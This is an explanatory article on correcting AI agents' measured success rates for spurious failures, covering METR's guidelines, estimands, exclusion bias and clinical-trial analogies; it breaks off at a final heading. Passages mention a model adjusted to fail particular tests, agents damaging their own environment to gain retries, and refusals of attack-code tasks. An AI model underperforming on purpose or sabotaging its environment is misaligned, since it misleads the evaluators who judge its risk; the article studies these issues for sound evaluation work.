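# Correcting AI agents' success rates for spurious failures

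## What spurious failures are and why evaluators correct for them

In the testing of AI agents, a spurious failure is a failed attempt whose cause is easy to fix and has little to do with the agent's abilities. For example, a bug in the software that assembles an agent's instructions might cut off the second half of a long programming task, so the agent submits an answer to half the problem and scores zero. The score is correct for that attempt, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the agent can program. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that measures whether AI models have abilities that could make them dangerous, includes truncated instructions among the examples in its testing guidelines.

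Evaluators who find a spurious failure may drop the run from the calculation, fix the bug and run the task again, or count the run as a success. These choices can produce quite different success rates, which developers and outside evaluators use to judge how much caution a model calls for.

### How an agent test works

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments, in pursuit of goals, with limited human input. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and executes its actions. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a test of an agent always tests both together. This is one reason failures are hard to interpret, since a broken scaffold can make a capable model score like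 a weak one.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators do several runs of each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the organization currently does six runs per task, about a thousand in all. The raw success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of runs, and it includes every failure, whatever the cause.

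Evaluators often summarize an agent's results on many tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of task they estimate the agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. That figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works on them. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

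Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, scaffolding or fine-tuning (further training on a small, targeted set of examples). A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or evaluator says stronger precautions are needed. Beth Barnes, who founded the organisation behind the guidelines, gave the example of a model that could improve the efficiency of running AI models by as much as a top research engineer could in a day, in a July 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

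Faults unrelated to ability are common enough to matter for all of these numbers. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark of building-engineering tasks, one agent had to collect weather data from inside a sandbox with networking switched off. An AI grader traced 11 of the 30 failures in one version of that test to the environment. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, set aside roughly 27% of trials because the infrastructure had failed. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. These figures count different things (failures, trials and tasks), so they should not be averaged. Faults can also go unnoticed until an evaluation is complete, as happened with a flaw in an agent's scaffold described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025).

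### METR's sorting of failures

METR's March 2024 guidelines are meant to produce a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, rather than what it can do exactly as it stands. They give several reasons for this. Someone may steal the model, or have legitimate access to it, and fine-tune it. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tests while it keeps most of the underlying ability.

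No evaluator can carry out all of that improvement in advance. The proposal is to do some basic elicitation, then treat the remaining failures differently depending on how easily somebody could fix them. It sorts them into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs.

Spurious failures meet three conditions. They are unrelated to the agent's underlying level of capability, they can be removed with a small amount of training data, a little work on the scaffold or a bug fix, and a fix that works for one set of tasks works for nearly all others. They can change a score by a very large amount. Bugs always count as spurious failures, but the category is much wider. An ethical refusal counts because light fine-tuning would probably remove it. Submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of the token budget (the amount of text the agent may process) left also counts, because the scaffold could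 display the remaining budget and remind the agent to check.

Cases like these, where the model is working but behaves unhelpfully, call for judgment, and METR offers some tests for whether the failure is spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake. It should be possible to train GPT-4, a leading model of the time, to recognise examples with high accuracy. The mistake should also recur, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are meets this last test. If its estimates of how many tokens an approach will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, that counts as a real failure.

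Real failures have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. For example, the model may reason incorrectly about a tricky technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in its context (the text it has available to work from). Even a correctly classified real failure doesn't prove that the model itself has hit a limit, because METR allows that the cause may be overly simple scaffolding, where the ideal tools would take a lot of labour to build.

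A tradeoff is easy to correct on any particular task, but there may be no correction that works across all tasks. For example, one agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Another has a browsing tool that misreads certain websites, each of which needs its own handling. Under the guidelines, the second failure counts as underperformance by the agent if fixing it would mean tailoring the tool to the test, even though it looks like a bug.

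An evaluator may treat tradeoffs as spurious and correct them whenever they appear, or may work on them beforehand using a separate set of practice tasks (the "dev set") and then count any that remain in the actual test as real. Because the guidelines allow either approach, two evaluators could follow them faithfully, read the same transcripts and report different success rates.

### The permitted remedies

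Most of the correcting should happen on the dev set. There the evaluator finds the most important causes of failure, fixes what can be fixed, and repeats. The loop ends once no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has either dealt with every major type of failure or dealt with the top five and watched new types take their place. Only then does the agent attempt the test set. Real failures that turn up at that stage stay failures. For spurious ones METR allows three remedies:

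- fix the fault and run the task again;
- patch over the fault and let the agent continue from that point;
- count the run as a success.

For the truncated instructions, an evaluator using the first remedy would fix the prompt code and restart the run. Under the second, the evaluator would give the agent the missing text partway through and let it continue. Under the third, the evaluator would record a success, which credits the agent with remaining work that nobody has seen it do. The list doesn't include dropping the run, though evaluators elsewhere routinely do this. The guidelines also limit the analyst's discretion and let a third party review how failures are handled.

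Barnes explained the purpose of patching on the AXRP podcast with an example. When her team tested GPT-4 before its release, the model was poor at using web browsers, but the team expected better browsing tools soon. So a person acted as the browser under fixed rules, describing the page when asked and clicking the button the model named. Barnes said that if every task fails for the same temporary reason, the evaluator learns nothing about how the model would do without that obstacle. When the team removed one obstacle for GPT-4, they generally found another, which made them more confident in their low estimate of the model's abilities than the original failures could have.

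METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are natural clusters or respond to fixes in the way it expected. Barnes told AXRP about one prediction that proved correct. Early GPT-4 would refer to text that wasn't there, her team judged this easy to train away and corrected it by hand, and later models mostly stopped doing it. But this is a single case, recalled by the person who made the prediction, so it is weak evidence for the whole classification. Even so, in 2026 METR still adjusts its set-up on a dev set to deal with spurious failures, and still restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

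### Why the direction of error matters

An agent's success on a task is better evidence about its ability than a failure is. An agent that completes a task honestly can do it, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have failed for some other reason. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that once you have seen a model do something, you know it has the capability, but that "we don't have good evidence of upper bounds".

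Faults in a test weaken the evidence that a failed run provides about an agent's ability. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent able to do a task completes it nine times in ten when everything works, and an unable agent never completes it. One success then shows that an agent is able. One failure is ten times as likely to come from the unable agent as from the able one, which is decent evidence of inability. If a flaky tool ruins three runs in ten at random, the able agent fails 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and a single failure is only 2.7 times as likely to come from the unable agent. More runs can make up for this, since six failures out of six are still almost 400 times as likely to come from the unable agent. But if the fault is in the task itself and affects every run, able and unable agents both always fail, so no number of failures provides evidence about ability. Zero successes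 over many attempts can therefore indicate a problem with the test, and Anthropic advises that with the strongest current models such a score most often means that the task is broken, not that the agent is incapable.

A success can also be misleading, for example if a scoring bug rewards a wrong answer or the agent finds the solution online. METR recommends a similar correction for these "spurious successes", but under tighter conditions, because a developer who wants a low score could get one by declaring inconvenient successes spurious. It advises evaluators to alter and rerun a task only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if a new trial with humans shows it to be significantly easier than first measured.

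An evaluator can argue that a model has crossed a threshold by pointing to things it did, but an argument that it is below the threshold rests on things it failed to do. Each spurious failure left in the count makes the model look safer than it is. In November 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, posed a low risk both of speeding up AI research more than tenfold and of acquiring and defending the resources to run independently of humans. The case drew partly on the model's written reasoning and on assurances from OpenAI, but much of it rested on a measured time horizon that was still below a dangerous level when projected six months ahead. That measurement supports the conclusion only if the failures behind it reflect the model's real limits, so METR reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine, but others came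 from tasks that were ambiguously worded or assumed tools the agent didn't have. In July 2026, OpenAI warned more generally that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers give that a system is safe enough to use.

An evaluator who excuses every doubtful failure out of caution risks overstating what the model can do. METR acknowledges in its notes on the guidelines that wrongly treating failures as spurious has this effect, and a developer may then take burdensome precautions against an ability the model doesn't have.

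A run with a visible fault might have failed even without the fault. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench under different memory and processor limits. Under strict limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, often because the system killed a container (the sealed-off environment in which the agent works) for exceeding its allocation. Tripling the allocation cut the errors to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Counting all of them as successes would have added 5.8 percentage points to the score under the strict limits, most of which the agent hadn't earned.

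The agent can also cause the fault itself. In *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate computer infrastructure, evaluators retry without a score if setup fails before the agent starts work. After that point, an unreachable machine or a disabled network interface counts against the agent that caused it, so that no agent can get a second attempt by breaking its own environment.

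## What a corrected success rate is meant to estimate

Before correcting a success rate, an evaluator has to decide exactly what quantity it should estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, the method of calculation, and the estimate, the resulting number. Two evaluators can analyze the same runs correctly and still publish different success rates because their estimands differ.

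*New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, applies the term to AI benchmarks. A single accuracy figure might describe how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST argues that results are clearer when evaluators say which they mean. Besides this ambiguity about which tasks a success rate covers, spurious failures create another about the conditions under which the agent attempts them.

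### Three estimands

One possible target is the success rate of the system exactly as tested, including any faults in the model, scaffold or tools. This suits someone who wants to know how reliable a product is. A customer whose refund doesn't go through has the same problem whether the model misread the refund policy or the database connection dropped. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of business workflows in which agents attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times, and it counts system errors as unsuccessful trials. A rate measured this way describes a product only if the test equipment resembles the product's own. If the fault is in the evaluator's servers, which no customer will use, the raw success rate is accurate for the test but too low for the product.

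A second target is the success rate the same model, scaffold, prompts and budget would achieve if the network, tools and task materials worked as intended. This is the usual target for someone asking about the model's ability, though strictly it describes the model together with its scaffold. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) separates failures unrelated to competence, such as a dropped connection or an exhausted usage quota, from bad answers given in a working environment. The benchmark's software retries only the former, because retrying bad answers would turn the score into a best-of-several result. It reports metrics both with and without the retries, so readers can tell an unreliable provider from a weak agent.

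The third is the success rate the model could reach after moderate further elicitation. METR's guidelines aim at this quantity, which matters for worst-case questions about safety. It describes a changed system that nobody has yet built or run, so it is the hardest of the three to measure. It is also the easiest to leave vague, because a day of rewriting prompts and a month of fine-tuning could both count as moderate elicitation and could lead to quite different success rates.

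### One formula for all the corrections

Suppose an agent makes N runs, with s successes and q spurious failures. The other N − s − q runs are real failures and earn nothing under any of the corrections. The corrected success rate is

(s + r·q) / N

where r is the imputed success rate, the share of the spuriously failed runs that the evaluator treats as successes.

Let r be the fraction of spurious failures that would have been successes without the fault. The raw success rate sets r = 0, and counting every spurious failure as a success sets r = 1. With repair and rerun, the evaluator measures r by fixing the fault, repeating the affected runs and counting how many succeed.

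Exclusion seems to avoid the question, since the evaluator just divides s by the N − q runs that remain. But it also implies a value of r, which we can find by setting the two expressions equal:

(s + r·q) / N = s / (N − q)

Multiplying both sides by N and subtracting s leaves r·q = s·N/(N − q) − s, and the right-hand side simplifies to s·q/(N − q). Dividing by q gives

r = s / (N − q)

Dropping the runs affected by spurious failures gives the success rate among the unaffected runs. Keeping the faulty runs and assuming they would have succeeded as often as the others gives the same rate. That assumption is reasonable if the faults occurred at random, but doubtful if they occurred mostly on hard tasks.

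In an example with 100 runs, 40 succeed and 30 fail spuriously. The table includes a hypothetical rerun in which 12 of those 30 succeed.

| Correction | Imputed success rate (r) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 0 | 40% |
| Repair and rerun | 12/30 = 0.40 | 52% |
| Exclusion | 40/70 ≈ 0.57 | 57% |
| Count as success | 1 | 70% |

The lowest and highest figures always differ by q/N, here 30 percentage points, so the choice of correction matters less when faults are rarer. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, 11 of 2,073 planned runs ended without a score after runtime failures. The study's scored-only analyses exclude such runs, while its paired comparison of scaffolds counts them as unsuccessful. These treatments correspond to different values of r, but with so few runs affected, the choice of r could change a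 success rate pooled over those experiments by at most about half a percentage point.

A single r is also a simplification, because some faults hide more successes than others. An agent that refuses an easy task might nearly always succeed without the refusal. An agent whose container runs out of memory might nearly always fail anyway, as most did in Anthropic's experiment with resource limits. If there are several kinds of fault, the evaluator can replace r·q with the sum r₁·q₁ + r₂·q₂ + …, with one term for each kind of fault.

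The estimand determines q as well as r. Suppose 20 of the 30 spurious failures were refusals and 10 were crashes caused by the evaluator's servers. An evaluator who wants the success rate with working equipment should correct only the crashes, so q is 10 and the answer lies between 40% and 50%. Excluding the crashes would give 40/90, or 44%. The 57% in the table comes from also excluding the refusals, which aren't equipment faults. If the evaluator instead wants the success rate after further elicitation, all 30 are eligible for correction and the range extends to 70%. That range still leaves out any real failures that more elicitation might have fixed.

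### The precedent in clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem. When a patient stops taking the drug because of side effects, or needs a "rescue" medication, it is no longer obvious what the final measurement means. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) describes E9(R1) as an attempt to reduce confusion over which effect a trial was estimating. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry experts, endorsed E9(R1) in November 2019, and the FDA and the European Medicines Agency later adopted it.

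The guidance defines "intercurrent events" as events that occur after treatment begins and affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements. It describes five strategies for handling them, each for a different clinical question. The guidance covers trials of medicines, so the right-hand column below is an analogy.

| Strategy | In a clinical trial | In an agent test |
|---|---|---|
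| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred | Score the final result, whatever went wrong on the way |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome, so that stopping because of toxicity is a failure | Record a crash as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome had the event not occurred | Repair the fault and rerun |
| While on treatment | Use the response up to the event | Credit the steps completed before the fault |
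| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the event (or only those who would) | Study only tasks on which the fault would not occur |

The raw success rate corresponds to the first two rows. *When Agents Fail* (2026) gives a clear example of the first row. If an agent's result is correct and the software behind it then exits abnormally, the run still counts as an official success, and a separate measure records that it didn't end cleanly.

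Success with working equipment and success after further elicitation are both hypothetical estimands, and the FDA asks anyone using one to specify the scenario. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. Similarly, "if the search tool had worked" could mean that the tool never fails, or that it fails with a clear error message and the agent can try another route. An agent could do well in the first scenario and badly in the second.

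Exclusion differs from the principal stratum strategy, although the two look similar. A principal stratum is a group of patients defined by whether they would have the event under each treatment. Dropping the patients who actually had the event leaves a different group in each arm of the trial. The FDA considers it very difficult to justify simply comparing the event-free patients on the assumption that the events are unrelated to treatment. The same problem can arise when comparing two AI models. If one model favours solutions that use more memory, it will crash on different tasks from the other, and after exclusion the two success rates will describe different sets of tasks.

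The guidance also distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which would have been useful but which nobody collected. *InfraBench* makes a similar distinction by retrying setup failures, because the agent has not yet made an attempt that could be interpreted. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, allows evaluators to replace an attempt that an infrastructure fault has invalidated. If a task remains unavailable, they must treat the whole evaluation as incomplete and may not drop the task from the denominator to improve the score.

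The biggest difference from medicine is that an evaluator can often find out what would have happened without the fault by starting a fresh copy of the agent in a fresh environment. A patient who has taken rescue medication can't relive the same weeks without it, so estimates of what would have happened depend on strong assumptions. When a rerun is practical, assuming a value of r is harder to defend, at least if the target is success with working equipment.

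When a rerun isn't affordable, an evaluator can use a tipping-point analysis, one of the examples in the FDA's advice on sensitivity analysis. It finds how wrong an assumption has to be before the conclusion changes. Suppose the 100-run example is part of a safety assessment, and a success rate of 50% would trigger stronger precautions. Solving (40 + 30r)/100 = 0.5 gives r = 1/3, so the evaluator only needs to know whether at least 10 of the 30 affected runs would have succeeded. The guidance also calls for choosing the estimand before the trial and for reporting how many intercurrent events of each kind occurred and when. If an agent test reported the equivalent counts, a reader who prefers a different estimand could recalculate the success rate.

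### Hard cases

Suppose a model refuses to write attack code during a security test. If the target is the reliability of the system as tested, the refusal is a failure, even if the developer wanted the model to refuse. It is also a failure if the target is success with working equipment, because no equipment broke. *ThunderSync* accordingly scores refusals as failed attempts. For a worst-case safety estimate, however, the evaluator should correct for the refusal, as METR's guidelines advise. The right r is then the success rate the same model would have on the refused tasks if it stopped refusing. Counting the refusals as successes assumes that the model could have written all of the code. Excluding them assumes that the refused tasks were no harder than the accepted ones, which is implausible if the model refuses the most dangerous requests and those are also the most difficult.

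A correction is harder to justify when the agent broke its own environment. If it disables the network interface it was using, the run is a failure under both of the first two estimands, because the equipment worked until the agent interfered. *InfraBench* gives an attempt zero if the damage prevents the checking software from running at all. Excluding such runs would reward destructive agents. An agent that completes 40 tasks out of 100 and wrecks the environment in another 30 would score 57% instead of 40%. The FDA similarly notes that a patient's inability to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that the drug won't help them. Under the third estimand, the answer depends on why the agent caused the damage. The failure is spurious if one standing instruction not to touch the interface would prevent the damage on nearly all tasks, but probably not if the agent misunderstood how the network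 was set up.

Running out of tokens is harder to classify, because the evaluator chose the limit. Both *From Evidence to Action* and *ThunderSync* score a run as unsuccessful when the agent is responsible for exhausting its budget. This is correct for estimating the success rate of the system as tested, and also that of the system with working equipment if the budget is a deliberate part of the test. But a limit can make a test measure something the evaluator did not intend. *Benchmarks as Software* found that, under time limits, much of the apparent difference in ability between scaffolds was a difference in speed. More than half of the failed trials on the paper's repaired version of Terminal-Bench were timeouts, and for some scaffolds the share was about 68%. With more time, a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 closed, and a 30-point gap on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to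 5 points.

The benchmark's maintainers kept the limits but raised them where a known correct solution, or the software that checks it, could not run reliably. They aimed to allow at least 1.5 times the resources these needed. In effect, they treated an unworkable limit as a fault in the test setup and a tight but workable one as part of the task. This rule is sensible for the second estimand but doesn't settle the third, because someone with money can buy the agent more time and tokens. An evaluator who wants a worst-case estimate has to specify the budget such a person might have and, ideally, test with it.

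The last case is a tool that will be equally broken in deployment. Suppose a browsing tool garbles certain web pages and the company plans to ship its product with the same tool. Correcting for the fault would overstate how reliable the product is. The FDA warns about the same mistake in medicine, where a trial becomes a poorer guide to practice if it includes measures to prevent events that would normally occur. The correction is right for someone who wants to know what the model can do with a working tool. The corrected rate describes a product that doesn't exist yet, but it could help the company decide whether to spend its time on the browsing tool or the model.

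If the success rate is meant to estimate the worst case, whether to correct for failures caused by a broken browser tool depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. A thief who has the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can connect it to a better browser, so the evaluator should correct for the failures. A user who can reach the model only through the company's product may be stuck with the broken browser, so for that user the evaluator should count the failures until the company fixes the browser or lets users connect a different one.

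## Excluding spurious failures from the calculation

Excluding spurious failures is the easiest way to correct for them, because the evaluator doesn't have to repair anything or run the agent again. But the remaining runs may differ from the excluded ones in ways that affect the success rate.

### Dropping single runs or whole tasks

If a network outage ruins two of an agent's six runs at a task, the evaluator can drop those two and estimate the agent's success rate on that task from the other four. The task still counts towards the overall score, but its estimate is based on fewer runs. If the task itself is faulty, for example because its instructions contradict the scoring software, the fault affects all six runs and the evaluator has to drop the whole task. The remaining data contains no direct evidence about how the agent would have done on it.

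Dropping tasks also changes what the benchmark covers. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks and repaired them. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, 19 of the 28 were hard, 7 medium and 2 easy, so dropping them would have removed mostly hard tasks. After the repairs, success rates averaged across agents ranged from under 2% on one of these tasks to 95% on another. An evaluator who had dropped all 28 and assumed that agents would succeed on them as often as on the rest would have been badly wrong about many of them.

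Some developers drop unsuitable tasks before they release a benchmark. *SpatialBench* (2025), a set of 146 problems on analysing gene activity across tissue samples, leaves out problems that its developers couldn't score reliably without subjective judgment. This filtering helps define the benchmark, and every agent later faces the same tasks. Evaluators also drop tasks when they analyse a particular model, and the score then no longer describes the full set of tasks. METR, for example, calculated a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with seven tasks removed.

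If the aim is only to compare models, it helps to exclude the same tasks for all of them. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, sampled 32 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs. One task's container failed to build for every model, so O'Connor compared the models on the other 31.

### What exclusion assumes about the missing runs

For a single task, exclusion rests on the assumption that the excluded runs would have succeeded as often as the kept ones if the fault hadn't occurred. Let f be the share of runs the evaluator excludes, a the success rate of the kept runs, and b the success rate the excluded runs would have had. The success rate with working equipment would be

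(1 − f)·a + f·b

Suppose an evaluator excludes a fraction f of the runs, the kept runs succeed at rate a, and the excluded runs would have succeeded at rate b. The evaluator then reports a, but the correct rate is (1 − f)·a + f·b, so the error is f·(a − b). For example, if f is 30%, a is 60% and b is 20%, the correct rate is 48% and exclusion overstates it by 12 percentage points. The error is small if few runs are excluded or if a and b are similar.

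Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Data is missing completely at random if the chance of losing a run doesn't depend on the task, the agent or the result. Suppose a storage fault deletes one result file in twenty after all the runs have finished, whatever the files contain. The surviving files are a random sample of the originals, so excluding the lost runs makes the estimated success rate slightly noisier but doesn't bias it.

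Data are missing at random if the chance of losing a run depends on something the evaluator has recorded, such as task length, but successful and failed runs that are alike in that respect are equally likely to be lost. Suppose the evaluator runs short tasks on new machines and long tasks on old ones that corrupt half of their result files. Long runs go missing more often than short ones, but a successful long run is as likely to go missing as a failed one. Excluding the missing runs still works if the evaluator calculates the success rates for short and long tasks separately before combining them.

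Data are missing not at random if the chance of losing a run depends on how it turned out, or would have turned out, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a task might tend to load enormous files and run out of memory. The crashes then remove runs that would have failed anyway, and excluding them makes the agent look more capable than it is. The bias can also go the other way if the correct solution uses more memory than the wrong ones, because the crashes then remove runs that would have succeeded.

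Excluding crashed runs can overstate the success rate. In Anthropic's experiment with memory limits, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding them would have amounted to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the other runs, which is too high a rate unless most of the others failed too. On one task, which required fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large collection of data-science packages and, under tight limits, ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others avoided the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

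Suppose an agent takes the heavy approach in 60 of its 100 runs at a task like this, and crashes every time. It takes the lean approach in the other 40 and succeeds in 30 of them. Excluding the crashed runs gives a success rate of 75%. If the heavy approach would have worked half the time with enough memory, the correct figure is 60%. The evaluator can see from the logs which approach the agent took in each run, but can't estimate how often the heavy approach works, because none of those runs finished.

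An evaluator can't determine from the surviving results whether data are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on the missing results. The evaluator has to reason from the cause of the fault or rerun some of the affected runs. Even a fault that occurs at random can cause bias if the evaluator looks for it only among failed runs.

### How pooling different tasks causes errors

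Exclusion can give the wrong answer even when the assumption holds for every task. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on short tasks and succeeds in 90. It also starts 100 runs on long tasks, where its true success rate is 20%, but crashes end half of these runs regardless of how well the agent is doing. Of the 50 long runs that finish, 10 succeed.

| Tasks | Runs started | Runs finished | Successes | Success rate among finished runs |
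|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Long | 100 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Pooled | 200 | 150 | 100 | 67% |

Without the crashes, the agent would have succeeded in about 110 of the 200 runs, or 55%. The raw success rate is 50%, which is too low because about 10 of the crashed runs would have been successes. Dropping the crashed runs and pooling the rest gives 67%, which is further from 55% than the raw rate is. Averaging the success rates for short and long tasks gives the correct rate, (90% + 20%)/2 = 55%.

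Pooling fails here because long tasks made up half of the planned runs but only a third of the finished ones. The pooled calculation implicitly assumes that 67% of the crashed runs would have succeeded (the imputed success rate r), but all of them were long runs, which succeed only 20% of the time.

The size of the error depends on how closely faults track difficulty. If the evaluator plans the same number of runs for every task, the pooled success rate exceeds the correct one by

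−Cov(p, f) / (1 − f̄)

where p is the agent's true success rate on a task, f is the share of that task's runs that go missing, f̄ is the average of f, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. In the example the covariance is −0.0875 and f̄ is 0.25, so the error is 0.117, or about 12 percentage points. There is no error if success rates and fault rates are uncorrelated. If the agent's easiest tasks lose the most runs, pooling makes the agent look worse than it is.

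Evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating a success rate for each task and then averaging across tasks. *SpatialBench* does this with three runs per problem, and *InfraBench* with three attempts at each of its 12 tasks. Averaging by broad categories is less reliable. If a "long" category includes both three-hour and ten-hour tasks, and the ten-hour tasks crash more often, the error reappears within that category.

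Averaging by task makes the result noisier, though, because a task with one surviving run counts as much as a task with six. For a task that an agent completes half the time, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 20 percentage points with six runs and 50 with one. An evaluator could reduce the noise by giving less weight to tasks with few surviving runs, but that would bring back some of the bias from pooling.

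### Why long tasks lose more runs

Longer runs are more likely to hit a random fault. If the chance of a fatal fault is 2% in each hour, a one-hour run has a 2% chance of being ruined, an eight-hour run 15% and a 24-hour run 38%. Long runs also tend to make more calls to outside services and build up more files, so more can go wrong. Agents usually succeed less often on long tasks, so pooled exclusion disproportionately removes runs of the tasks they are worse at, and overstates the success rate.

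The same thing can happen within a single task. On one attempt, an agent might see the solution quickly and finish in an hour, while on another it might spend six hours trying approaches that don't work. The slower attempt is more likely to be interrupted by a fault and was probably less likely to succeed. Excluding it inflates the agent's success rate, even though the fault occurred at a random time.

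Excluding spurious failures sometimes leaves a task with no usable runs, though this shouldn't happen often by chance. At a 38% loss rate, a task with three runs would lose all of them about 5.5% of the time, and a task with six runs about 0.3%. If a task loses all six, the evaluator should suspect a fault that affects every run of that task.

If a task has no runs left, averaging by task doesn't help, because that task has no success rate to include. Suppose an agent averages 60% on nine tasks and the tenth has no data. Its success rate across all ten is between 54% and 64%, depending on how it would have done on the tenth. Reporting 60% assumes that the missing task was of average difficulty for this agent. If the missing task was the longest of the ten, estimating its success rate from the next-longest tasks would be more reasonable, though still a guess. The alternatives are to report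 the range or to treat the evaluation as incomplete.

### Recent studies' rules for missing runs

Recent agent studies disagree about which runs to drop, partly because they differ on what counts as the agent and what counts as its equipment. *InfraBench* retries setup failures but scores any damage the agent causes. It also keeps runs that end in a timeout or an abnormal exit, and its evaluators check the system's state as usual. Each agent has 36 scheduled attempts, and any attempt without a result scores zero, so an agent could lose points for a missing result that wasn't its fault.

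O'Connor keeps all errors in the denominator, including timeouts, and reports the error rate next to the success rate. This avoids having to judge which errors were the agent's fault, but it makes the success rate closer to a measure of the whole system's reliability than of the model's ability with working equipment. Many of the errors may well have been part of what the study was meant to measure, because O'Connor was testing whether models could use an unfamiliar programming language to write programs that control their own operation.

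*Benchmarks as Software* takes nearly the opposite approach in its breakdown of failures. It keeps only runs that ended in a success, a completed but wrong answer, or a timeout. This rule excluded roughly 27% of runs, for causes such as interruptions by the model provider, login errors and crashed containers. Excluding so many runs could make the success rate quite inaccurate. If, hypothetically, 60% of the kept runs had succeeded, the success rate across all the runs with working infrastructure could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

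An evaluator can also exclude runs from one calculation but count them in another. *StopLoss* (2026), a paper on training agents to predict failure and stop early, leaves runs without a verdict out of its analysis of those predictions, because there is no known result to compare them with. But it divides by the original number of tasks when calculating solve rates, which has the same effect as counting the missing runs as failures. For one agent, 499 of 500 runs were available and 355 succeeded, so excluding the missing run would raise the solve rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

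*ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for embodied tasks, sets a stricter rule for comparisons between two agents or conditions. If a fault may have affected one run in a matched pair, the evaluator must drop both runs so that the two sides still cover the same tasks. The paper also requires evaluators to fix the exclusion rules and the main denominator before they see any results. If they planned to include every launched run, they can report a figure without the faulty runs only as a supplementary check.

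*From Evidence to Action* counts unscored runs as failures, which keeps every planned run in its paired comparison of scaffolds. Under this rule, a scaffold could look worse only because a provider's service failed during its runs. The rule made no difference in the main evaluation, because every planned run received a score.

### Reporting how many runs remain

*From Evidence to Action* reports coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score, separately from success rates. The missing runs could change the success rate across all planned runs by at most 100% minus the coverage.

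A single coverage figure can hide where the losses occurred. In the pooling example, overall coverage is 75%, which combines 100% for short tasks with 50% for long ones. A similar problem arose in an additional experiment in *From Evidence to Action*, which tested whether agents judged a proposed action better when they received the evidence or when they had to gather it themselves. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold, 1,786 of 1,980 planned runs received scores, for a coverage of 90%, but all 194 missing runs came from just four of the combinations.

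The experiment's design made these losses worse. Each of its 33 tasks came in three versions, and the agents attempted each version under both conditions. A task entered the paired comparison only if all six runs had scores. If 10% of runs go missing independently, only about 53% of tasks will have all six. Each of the two combinations that used the Qwen model had only one complete task left. The study reported coverage for these combinations but no accuracy estimates, and it warned against ranking the agents that had incomplete data, because their results came from different subsets of tasks.

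When only a few runs are missing, the evaluator can test whether they affect the result. One part of *The Organization of Inference* (2026) planned 720 runs on SWE-bench tasks and obtained a result for all but one. It analysed the data with the missing run counted as a failure and again with it counted as a success, and the measured difference between conditions changed by about 0.4 percentage points. This check was especially useful because the missing run was arguably an ordinary failure, since it ended after the agent requested a tool that the rules prohibited.

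*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) made a similar check on a larger scale, with 882 runs for each agent set-up. The evaluators reran any run in which the test equipment, not the agent, had determined the outcome. A simulated user interacted with the agents, and an audit of 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. When such an error affected a measure, the evaluators excluded the run from that measure. Including the excluded runs would have changed no set-up's completion rate or trust rate by more than 0.8 percentage points.

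### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

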